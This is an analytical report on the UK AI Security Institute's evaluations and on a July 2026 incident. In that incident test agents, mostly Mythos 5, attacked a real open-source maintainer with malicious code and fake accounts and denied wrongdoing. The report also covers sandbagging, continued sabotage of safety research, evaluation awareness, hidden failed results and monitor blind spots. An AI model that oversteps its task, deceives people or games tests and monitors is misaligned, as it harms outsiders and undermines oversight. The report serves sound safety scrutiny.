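So few people finished that the researchers could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes only that there was probably no large effect. It also mentions signs that people with AI needed fewer attempts at some tasks and finished some of them earlier.

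The two results are compatible. A novice can have excellent instructions and still contaminate a sample or misread an instrument, and much of a trained biologist's knowledge is manual skill. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and its results came out in February 2026. The institute can run its question sets on a new model within days, while a study that needs eight weeks of laboratory time will usually describe models that the companies have already replaced. This one therefore provides little evidence about the models on sale in December 2026.

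Models working alone also did better on individual steps than on the whole task. The institute asked them to design plasmids, circular pieces of DNA commonly used in genetic engineering. The finished design is a text file, so the task needs no laboratory skills. Models became good at finding the right components in online databases but still struggled to complete a design from start to finish.

EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* repeated this finding in October 2026, but the finding dates from December 2025 and covers models released up to October 2025. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* separately compares models with PhD biologists who could also write code. The models matched or beat the biologists on well-documented technical steps and had mixed results on tasks that needed creativity. SecureBio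 concluded that AI was widening access to some steps but not yet automating the whole process.

The Effective Altruism Forum post argues that all these studies recruit the wrong people, because help for experts matters more than help for novices and will come first. A lack of manual skills held back Active Site's volunteers. Trained biologists already have those skills, so a model's knowledge could be worth more to them. But there are far fewer trained biologists than novices, and governments worry about novices because AI might increase the number of people capable of an attack. The institute says it wants to measure uplift for a range of users.

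### Training a model to persuade

Persuasion is easier to study, because a conversation takes minutes and researchers can debrief participants afterwards. The main study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. Several of the researchers worked at the institute. The team had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues.

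Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that no model had tried to persuade. If the control group finished at 50 and the other group at 60, the effect was 10 points. Everyone could have moved a little or a few people a lot, so a 10-point effect does not mean that 10% of people changed sides.

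The study tested several ways of making a model more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. Telling the model to use facts and evidence helped more. It produced an effect of 10.6 points, 27% larger than the 8.3 points from a basic instruction to be persuasive.

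The largest relative gain, up to 51%, came from training for persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues used more than 56,000 conversations to train a second model that predicted how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the second model selected the one with the largest predicted shift. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, which seems to be the source of the 51% figure.

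The headline gain is about three points on a 100-point scale, for one small model. The leading commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average from the same method. But the small model's result is more worrying, because anyone can download that model, and the training made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

The *Trends Report* says that persuasiveness rises with model size for both open-source models and the companies' own, which goes further than the study's evidence. The study found a reliable rise only among the open models, which the researchers had trained uniformly. For the companies' models, the estimated rise was 0.3 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, with a margin of error from −1.2 to +1.9 points.

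More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. The researchers used an AI system with web search to check 466,769 claims, after confirming on a sample that its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in only 62% of its claims when instructed to rely on facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a model with every setting chosen to persuade would have an effect of 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

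Models were more persuasive when they made more claims, but making false ones doesn't seem to have helped. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, its accuracy fell but its persuasiveness did not rise. A model that has to keep producing claims may run out of good ones. The person talking to it then comes away with more false information, even if that isn't what persuaded them.

### How long it lasts, and with whom

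A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the Science study retained between 36% and 42% of the original shift. In a later set of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) contacted 2,782 participants again after five to ten months. The average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, which was still distinguishable from zero, while the effect of human persuaders had shrunk to almost nothing.

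The human persuaders in those experiments included world champion debaters, whom the researchers paid to prepare, and professional fundraisers. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the fundraisers by 5.9. It wrote replies of nearly 300 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did only as well as debaters who had received extra coaching.

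One experiment measured behaviour as well as opinion. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. A donation is better evidence of persuasion than a rating on a slider, but people may give away a pound they have just received more readily than their own savings. About four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision to donate.

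The participants in the Science study came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All were fluent in English and had passed a short writing test. They could have stopped after two exchanges and still been paid, but they averaged seven, so many were evidently willing to discuss politics with an AI. Unpaid people can leave at any time, and the least interested voters probably would. In an election, voters would also hear from the other side, perhaps through a rival chatbot.

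The effects were still visible months later, which would be hard to explain if paid participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, a common worry about such studies. The size of the effect in a willing listener is therefore fairly well established. The main uncertainty is how many people would listen for nine minutes.

The institute has some evidence about ordinary chatbot use. In its survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, said they had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In a related experiment, people who researched political issues with AI gained about as much accurate knowledge as those who used a search engine. The models in the Science study had instructions to persuade, so the two results are compatible. Together they suggest that a chatbot's effect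 on voters depends heavily on what the people running it tell it to do.

### Emotional use

The institute's figures on emotional use of AI come from a survey of 2,028 British adults, matched to the census. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that 33% had turned to AI in the previous year for emotional support, company or social contact. The share was 8% for weekly use and 4% for daily use. If those were separate answers, 12% did so at least once a week. Most used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and only 5% used products designed for companionship. The summary of the *Trends Report* incorrectly gives the yearly figure as "over a third".

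Everyone in the survey had signed up to talk to an AI model for the next four weeks. People who dislike chatbots were probably less likely to volunteer, so the true national figures may be lower. The question was also broad. Someone who asked ChatGPT how to console a friend and someone who confides in a virtual partner every night could both have answered yes.

The four-week trial is more informative about harm. The researchers made five versions of one open-weight model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, by directly adjusting its internal activity. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. At first, participants rated the warmer versions as more engaging by 11 points out of 100, but the gap had shrunk to four points by the twentieth session. Users of the warmer versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, and four weeks of use brought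 no discernible benefit to their mental or social health.

The researchers were concerned because becoming attached to something while enjoying it less resembles the early stages of a habit. But the effects were moderate, and a month is a short time. The institute also studied an online forum for users of Character.AI, a companion app, and found more than 30 times the usual number of posts during one outage, many describing anxiety or lost sleep. These complaints are real, but people who coped well had little reason to post.

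### Whether a chatbot admits to being one

People can also trust a chatbot because they think it is human. AISI's *RealityTest*, a benchmark from June 2026, measures whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. The institute first surveyed about 500 British adults and found that most had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a person, usually in customer service.

The accompanying paper, *RealityTest* (2026), describes how 784 people in 49 countries wrote or spoke what they would say to find out whether a stranger was a bot. Only 31% of the 3,152 responses were direct questions. Others asked whether the stranger was married, or suggested a video call. The researchers gave each model a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, and put the questions to it. For the main results they used only the direct questions, on the reasonable view that a system that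 dodges "Are you a bot?" fails a minimum standard.

The rate at which models disclosed that they were AI ranged from 8% to 92% among 17 text models, and from 10% to 57% among six speech models. OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed this 13% of the time and its newer GPT-5.1 did so 86% of the time, so developers can evidently improve the rate. But when the researchers added one sentence telling the model never to say it was AI, even the models that had been most open disclosed it no more than 27% of the time.

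AISI also wrote that the phrasing of the question mattered far more than the choice of model. That is fair for speech, where phrasing explained 37% of the variation and the model 10%, but less so for text, where the figures were 26% and 18%.

Wynne's independent benchmark in *Is This a Bot?* suggests the problem is wider. All eight leading models tested obeyed instructions to hide that they were AI, and seven claimed to be human without such an instruction when the task rewarded it. A disclosure rule would therefore have to bind the businesses that deploy models as well as the companies that build them.

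### The distance from a study to harm

| Study | What it measured | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol writing (AI Security Institute) | Whether AI helps novices write instructions | Whether they could carry them out |
| Laboratory trial (Active Site) | Whether AI helps novices do the work | Newer models and trained users |
| Political persuasion (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Change in opinion after a conversation | How many people would have the conversation |
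| Emotional-use survey (Kirk and colleagues) | How common the use is | Whether it helps or harms |
| Four-week trial (Kirk and colleagues) | The effect of a warmer chatbot | Heavier use over years |
| Disclosure benchmark (AISI) | What models answer | Whether users believe it and lose by it |

The persuasion experiments support the strongest claim about harm, because they randomly assigned tens of thousands of people and measured whether their opinions changed. To estimate the effect on an election, a government would also need to know how many voters a campaign could reach and how soon before polling day, which it could find out. The emotional-use survey included no comparison, so even a perfect sample could not show whether chatbots make people lonely or people use them because they are already lonely.

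Biological risk is harder to study this way than persuasion, because the feared event is rare. Small average effects add up in an election, but a biological attack might take only one capable and determined person. A trial with 153 volunteers measures what typical novices achieve and would almost certainly include no one like that. Its negative result is therefore reassuring about most people, but it is much weaker evidence about exceptional ones.

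AI companies hold records of real use that could fill part of this gap. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic had flagged five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people used Claude for biological work with potential weapons applications. Anthropic did not claim that any of these users intended harm, and the same work can be part of developing a vaccine.

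## How models behave under test, and the incident of summer 2026

Most of the institute's results depend on the assumption that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines that assumption because the model may behave differently during the test. In November 2025 the institute called evaluation awareness a key issue for model evaluations in general.

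A model might behave better than usual during a test. Apollo Research (2026) warned that a system capable of deception could look harmless to testers and act differently after its release. A model might also hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. For example, it might give wrong answers to biology questions it could answer correctly. In December 2025 AISI published an exercise comparing ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

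When a model can recognise a test, the least reliable results are the reassuring ones, such as a low score or a finding that the model never tried to sabotage its user's work. Evidence of a dangerous ability is more reliable. A model can't fake completing a 32-step cyberattack, and a jailbreak that produces dangerous instructions has worked whether or not the model recognised the test. Awareness can still make such tests understate a danger.

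### How often models suspect a test

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute measured awareness in late 2025. The researchers gave each model the role of a research assistant inside an AI company and asked it to help with safety research that it could have sabotaged. They built the scenarios on Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model simulates the user and computer system that another model interacts with.

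The researchers looked for awareness in two ways. They had a language model search the transcripts for any mention of a test, then checked the flagged passages themselves. They also asked the models directly, either which of two transcripts was more likely to come from an evaluation or, at the end of a task, whether that task had been an evaluation.

The team simulated the kinds of task that the institute's own staff had done with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Models could barely tell the simulations from records of the real work. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, when guessing would have scored 50%. The models recognised the sabotage scenarios much more easily, often because the situations were unusually sensitive. Testers can make a simulated computer more convincing, but few users ever ask a chatbot to help change its successor's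 values, so the request itself may reveal that it is a test.

Unprompted, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases, or 36.3% when it reasoned in writing before answering. The figures for the pre-release Opus 4.5 were 12.7% and 17.1%. These rates overstate how often the models were convinced they were being tested, since many raised the possibility and later treated the scenario as real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but this is weak evidence that it didn't suspect one, because the researchers couldn't read its reasoning.

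The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models, but acknowledged that they might miss a model that sabotaged research only when it was confident it would not be caught.

In April 2026 the institute tested whether models would continue sabotage that had already begun. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues placed four newer Claude models partway through tasks of this kind. The institute reported that Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. None of the four started any sabotage, but the institute again listed rising evaluation awareness as a concern.

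That month the institute also tested how much an agent could learn from its surroundings. It put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform and tried to hide from the agent where it was running. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, according to AISI.

The most recent figures come from *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which the institute published in October, after the incident described below. The paper distinguishes between a model suspecting that testers are checking its conduct and a model concluding that its surroundings are fake. The two can distort results in opposite directions. A model that suspects a check may behave unusually well, while one that thinks its target is imaginary may attack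 more readily than it would attack a real person.

Mythos 5 said without prompting that its conduct might be being tested in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards, it identified the run as a test 45% of the time. Counting only unprompted remarks can therefore greatly understate a model's ability to recognise a test. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly stated in 24% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 89%. The researchers had simulated those results.

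### Three days in July

The incident happened during a routine comparison of two cyber ranges. The institute told the agents to retrieve a hidden flag from a simulated network. It connected them to the open internet so that they could download tools and have the same resources as a capable human attacker. This meant they could reach real people without escaping from the sandbox. The institute also ran the models with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off.

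UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 searched the public internet and found an open-source project that it mistakenly treated as part of the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the project on the code-sharing site GitHub, then created false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When a member of the public warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and used a second account to support the denial. The maintainer refused the code. The technical report's timeline, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, covers 34.5 hours.

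One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge. Later agents found and used accounts and material it had left behind, so the runs were no longer fully independent.

On the morning of 28 July the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff looked at the agent's activity, found the code it had submitted and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The behaviour had started three days earlier. Before publishing its account, the institute told GitHub about the incident, and GitHub helped it remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted.

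The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, though it acknowledged that some actions had a limited effect. The person who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, which the agent briefly gained access to. A less careful person might have opened the file on an ordinary computer. The institute wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

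### The contributing factors

The institute's 35-page technical report lists five possible contributing factors, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. The article mentions disabled safeguards, internet access and the lack of any explicit instruction about what the agents must not do online. The institute's shorter public account groups the causes somewhat differently and adds the agents' persistence, the difficulty of the task and the lack of monitoring designed for the evaluation.

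| Contributing factor | Change announced in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Open internet access | Staff must justify access instead of granting it by default; finer network controls in cyber ranges |
| Developers' classifiers switched off | None |
| No explicit limits on conduct online | Test designs that limit in advance what an agent can do |
| Hard tasks, some of them misconfigured | Extra checks that the intended solution works |
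| No monitoring built for the evaluation | Live monitoring that can flag or block actions |
| The agents' persistence | Analysis of the models' behaviour and an audit of past tests |

The misconfiguration may have mattered a good deal. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. But the misconfiguration can't be the whole explanation, because agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

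Leaving the classifiers off is defensible in a test of what a model can do. The institute kept them off in its October experiments, but a simulator answered the agents' commands and nothing reached the internet. By then, open internet access was no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

### The case against the testers

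Willison wrote that attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and disabled classifiers. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* similarly argued that models don't necessarily go rogue by themselves, but that testers can easily set them up to run an attack.

The institute had isolated the agents from its own systems, so Willison overstated his criticism when he wrote that it had no network sandboxing "at all". None of the agents tried to break into those systems. But the isolation also makes the criticism more serious, because the institute's precautions protected it much better than they protected the public. The institute already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it knew how to restrict an agent's access. It admitted that it had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and had not reconsidered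 quickly enough as models improved.

The AI Security Institute had also been warned. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, it published an account of an earlier cyber test that it had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model in that test ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. As in some of the July runs, the testers had misconfigured the task and the model could reach the open internet. The institute responded by further securing its own systems, but this did not protect software maintainers elsewhere.

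The institute wrote that the incident was "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover" in a controlled evaluation. The discovery was valuable, but the evaluation wasn't well controlled, because the agent could email strangers.

### The case against the model

Something about Mythos 5, and not just the set-up, evidently contributed to the behaviour. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%), while the other five models took none in the remaining 44 runs. The comparison isn't perfect, because the faulty prompts may not have affected every model equally.

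The October investigation tested this more carefully. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their full record with a summary and continue from it. In the incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas" in its summaries, so it resumed each time with the mistake already in its notes. Järviniemi and colleagues removed that language and added up to 16 corrections stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then had the model continue in a simulation, and separately asked it what would happen if it continued.

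After about four corrections, Mythos 5 usually answered that continuing would harm a real person and was outside its task. But with all 16 corrections in place, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs. A model's answers about right and wrong are therefore a poor guide to what it will do in the middle of a hard task, and a test that only asks questions would not have revealed the problem.

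The researchers also listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use one. Some answers treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was artificial. All 15 arguments supported the conclusion that allowed the agent to carry on. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded models for completing tasks even when their reasoning was bad, though they had no information about the training. They also relied heavily on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached its decisions.

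Anthropic had similar incidents in its own cyber evaluations, but it had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a misconfiguration had in fact connected it to the real internet. This made Claude's mistake easier to excuse, at least at first. Anthropic's analysis, which Järviniemi and colleagues cite, found that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards treating its targets as simulated, and that a monitoring program would probably have missed the behaviour in one incident because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. The institute also researches more broadly how people can oversee AI systems they do not fully trust.

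Some evidence suggests that Mythos 5's training did restrain it. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*, citing the institute's technical report, reports that the model's internal guardrails held it back from more extensive hacking. But they didn't reliably stop it from deceiving a stranger.

### Suspicions of publicity

The institute's disclosure followed others from the developers, including one about OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Out-Law noted that some commentators wondered whether the developers' incidents were a stunt to show off the power of their new tools. The suspicion is understandable, because a company selling a model that can hack may gain customers from publicity about that ability.

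It is much less convincing in the institute's case. The institute doesn't sell models, and its report described its own poor judgement about internet access. GitHub, which had no stake in making Mythos 5 look impressive, confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service. The institute may gain attention from an alarming discovery, but this one probably also weakened its argument for access to unreleased models.

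The two detailed analyses of the incident come from the organisation that ran the test and the company that made the model, so outside checking would help. The institute agreed to share the transcripts with METR, the American evaluator, for independent review.

### A risk outside the laboratory

The institute was at fault for exposing real people to the agents, and the exposure revealed a serious defect in Mythos 5. Better containment would have protected the maintainer, but it would not have fixed the model. Businesses also connect agents to the internet, because much of the work they want done requires it. They normally have the developer's safeguards switched on, and the institute saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. Still, it would be weak reassurance that the agent thought it was in a simulation, because models sometimes express that belief during real work. Järviniemi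 and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure showing that this happened in 0.76% of the company's internal use.

To find out how common the behaviour was, the institute built 100 simulated security challenges and ran eight models on them. It recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when a model stopped before doing so, the main reason the model gave.

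| Model | Runs with an attempt | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
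| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 made no attempts, but it stopped mostly because it expected or met practical obstacles, so it might attack if the task were easier. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for its working record in 153 of 200 runs, and its rate could have been higher if it had been able to continue. Astra's high rate is hard to interpret because the model usually stated that the results of its commands were fabricated.

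Mythos 5.1's rate looks much better than Mythos 5's. However, the newer Anthropic models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that their conduct was being tested. They may have become safer, or better at recognising when to behave. The institute and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The institute says it can't confidently attribute the improvement to better training. The comparison between the models also shows that by October the institute had obtained the model that Anthropic had withheld before launch, with its classifiers off and its full reasoning visible.

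More realistic simulations would help, but models are getting better at spotting them. Apollo Research argues that outside testers need access to a model's internal workings. Testers could then look for signs that the model knows it is being tested but doesn't say so, and alter its internal activity during a test to see whether its behaviour changes. The developer would have to agree to this access, which goes beyond a customer's account or even an early copy of the model with its safeguards off.

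## What happens to the findings, and the debate over legal powers

The institute can pass a finding to the model's developer, to other parts of the British state or to the public. Developers usually get the most detail and the public the least. On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, with their conclusions, and he quoted the letter to MPs the next day. But the institute can't make anyone act on its findings, and by the end of November two parliamentary committees wanted new laws.

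### What developers and security agencies learn

A developer needs to know how the red team got past its safeguards, because it can't easily repair a fault that it can't reproduce. The company then decides what to fix and how much to tell its customers. OpenAI, for example, reported in its own safety document that the institute took six hours to defeat GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. In *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, a commentary for the law firm Burges Salmon, Whittaker describes the testing with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary. A company could therefore ignore a report it didn't like, although OpenAI's accounts describe many repairs.

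The government has published much less about what the institute gives the security agencies. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, advises British organisations on defending their networks, so it has an obvious use for early warning of what a new model can attack. When the institute's partnership with Dstl, the defence laboratory, became public in February 2025, AI companies had recently announced plans to build their models into national security work, as the AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* pointed out. The armed forces might therefore use these models, so Dstl may want to know their weaknesses as well as what an enemy could do with them.

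GCHQ also spies, and a software flaw that a model discovers during a test could be useful for intelligence work as long as nobody fixes it. Since 2018 GCHQ has had a published process for deciding whether to tell a company about a flaw or keep it secret. The institute says it tells developers about the jailbreaks it finds, and the companies' accounts support this, but outsiders can't check whether it reports everything. Staff such as Adam Beaumont also carry knowledge between the two organisations.

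The NCSC also has information that the institute needs, because reports of attacks give some idea of what criminals do with models, and tests only measure what models can do. Organisations reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026). The increase fits the institute's finding that models are rapidly getting better at hacking, but some of it could also come from victims and investigators becoming more alert to signs of AI.

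### What the public learns

The AI Security Institute leaves models' names out of its *Trends Report*, but it also publishes detailed results for some named models.

One of these publications reported unfavourable findings about an OpenAI model. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests run before the model's release, but it came out 25 days after the launch. Supply-chain attacks reach their victims through software they rely on. The institute asked Astra only to complete a cyber evaluation, in a fully simulated setting, and found that it attacked outsiders more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. The institute had switched off the classifiers meant to block such activity, so customers faced less risk than the result might suggest.

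The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, introduces a harder test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models got through it. This answers an obvious objection to the older cyber ranges, that their builders always left a route for the attacker. The institute ran the tests with cyber safeguards disabled, which an ordinary customer couldn't arrange, so OpenAI was evidently still cooperating. When the report appeared, GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for almost three months and GPT-6.2 Astra for about two weeks.

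The institute readily names models when it reports what they can do or how they behave. It has been more reluctant to name them when it reports how quickly its testers broke their safeguards, and has mostly left the naming to developers. In practice, each company controls its own documents, and the institute chooses what to publish from its own work, subject to ministers' influence. For example, it published the November letter at Burnham's request.

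A member of the public can ask for more information under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which covers government departments. But the act exempts information that comes from GCHQ, and officials can withhold commercially sensitive material if they judge that the public interest favours doing so. Those exemptions probably cover much of what an outsider would want to see.

### Whether the secrecy is justified

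Secrecy is easiest to defend for jailbreak methods, which attackers could copy, and for test questions, which developers could train their models on.

Neither reason applies to most results. The institute could publish that a named model's safeguards lasted 10 minutes without explaining how the testers beat them. Attackers would then know which model to try first, so it would make sense to give the developer time for repairs before publishing. Security researchers commonly give software companies about 90 days before publishing a flaw, and the institute could set a similar deadline. This would work less well for jailbreaks than for ordinary flaws, since a variant of the old attack might still succeed. But buyers could at least compare products.

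Officials could also argue that companies will share less if they expect the institute to embarrass them. The evidence for this is weak so far. The institute published unflattering results about GPT-6 Astra in September, and OpenAI still let it test the next version with the safeguards off. But other companies might not accept such publicity, and the institute hasn't yet published a ranking of companies' safeguards.

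### Parliament waits for a meeting

MPs can hear evidence in private, so they could examine some of the work the institute keeps from the public. In his February 2025 letter about the institute's name change, Kyle promised to keep both Houses of Parliament updated on its work. But in the summer of 2026, one committee had trouble arranging a meeting with the institute.

During its inquiry into AI's effects on business and jobs, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee questioned the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and two other ministers on 8 July (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). The same month, it asked to meet the institute. On 7 September the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained in a letter to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), Byrne wrote that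 the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the institute had then offered a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. He called the meeting central to the inquiry and asked for a reply by 15 September.

The delay could have innocent explanations. In July the government abolished the institute's parent department, and the institute's agents attacked outsiders during a test. De Zoete became director only in August. These events would have kept the staff busy, but they also gave MPs good reason to want a meeting.

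The institute appeared before the committee on 13 October, about three months after the request. The committee had by then added innovation and science to its name and remit. The committee also heard that day from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, and then from representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Byrne said afterwards that senior officials had admitted the government had "still not decided how or when it will act".

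### The letter of 29 November

The institute had much less trouble reaching the Prime Minister, whose office it had joined in July. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) is four pages long and dated a Sunday. The government published it the next day, so de Zoete and Burnikell probably wrote it knowing that the public would read it.

Their main subject was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. They wrote that it "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Some of their evidence came from the companies. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice its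 researchers' pay, excluding shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

OpenAI's figure is a poor measure of how much research AI does. It compares the value of agents' usage with people's pay, and a company can run a lot of agents on ideas that lead nowhere. It also leaves out shares, which are often a big part of an AI researcher's pay, and this makes the ratio look larger. Anthropic's figure is closer to what the government needs to know, though it depends on what the company means by "led". By that measure, AI led only about a quarter of the work, but the change over six months is more striking than the level.

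De Zoete and Burnikell worried that AI might take over more of its own development while people became less able to monitor it. They wrote that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be enough for much more capable systems.

In the institute's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers, according to Faisal. When the model reviewed transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also read the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces as it works. A model's reasoning can make a bad action look acceptable, as Anthropic found when it analysed one of its own incidents, and a reviewer may believe that reasoning. This is a serious problem for companies that plan to use AI to supervise AI,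 since checking the reasoning would be one of the supervisor's main tasks.

GPT-6.2 Astra also suspected an examination in 85% of runs, so it may behave differently in real work.

The directors were more confident about current safety methods than about the future. They wrote that "on the current course" AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but that they "remain highly uncertain" about this. The published quotations include no probability or date for this outcome.

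Burnham read out the words "highly uncertain" when he quoted the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of committee chairs that questions the Prime Minister. His office left those words out of its press notice on his remarks, which quoted him saying that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point". Readers of the notice would have thought the government's advisers were more certain than they were.

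Burnham had other reasons for his announcement besides the letter. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind the day before the date on the letter. A cyberattack, probably aided by AI, had also disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions the previous week. The episode still shows that the institute can get a technical warning to the head of government and have him repeat it in public within a day.

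### Burnham's four principles

On 30 November Burnham set out four principles, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) calls "guardrails":

- People can control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
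- AI serves the public good, in fields such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies, to agree to a "Manchester Compact" based on these principles while Britain holds the group's presidency in 2027. He acknowledged that the world couldn't wait until the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027 to act. The institute is to publish details of proposed standards before a G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

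The institute already does much of what the second and third principles describe by agreement, and a law would strengthen both principles. An independent expert can check a developer's work only if the developer allows it or the law requires it. Burnham's office said he had asked the companies to be transparent and was offering them the institute's expertise, which leaves the companies to decide whether to allow such checks.

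The government has a suitable cybersecurity bill before Parliament, and according to Smith, ministers proposed adding powers to inspect AI companies. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office described the bill as a measure for essential services, data centres and managed IT providers, which would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The office mentioned a planned amendment about government services but not the inspection of AI developers. The press notice was short and may have left the proposal out.

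### What the institute cannot do

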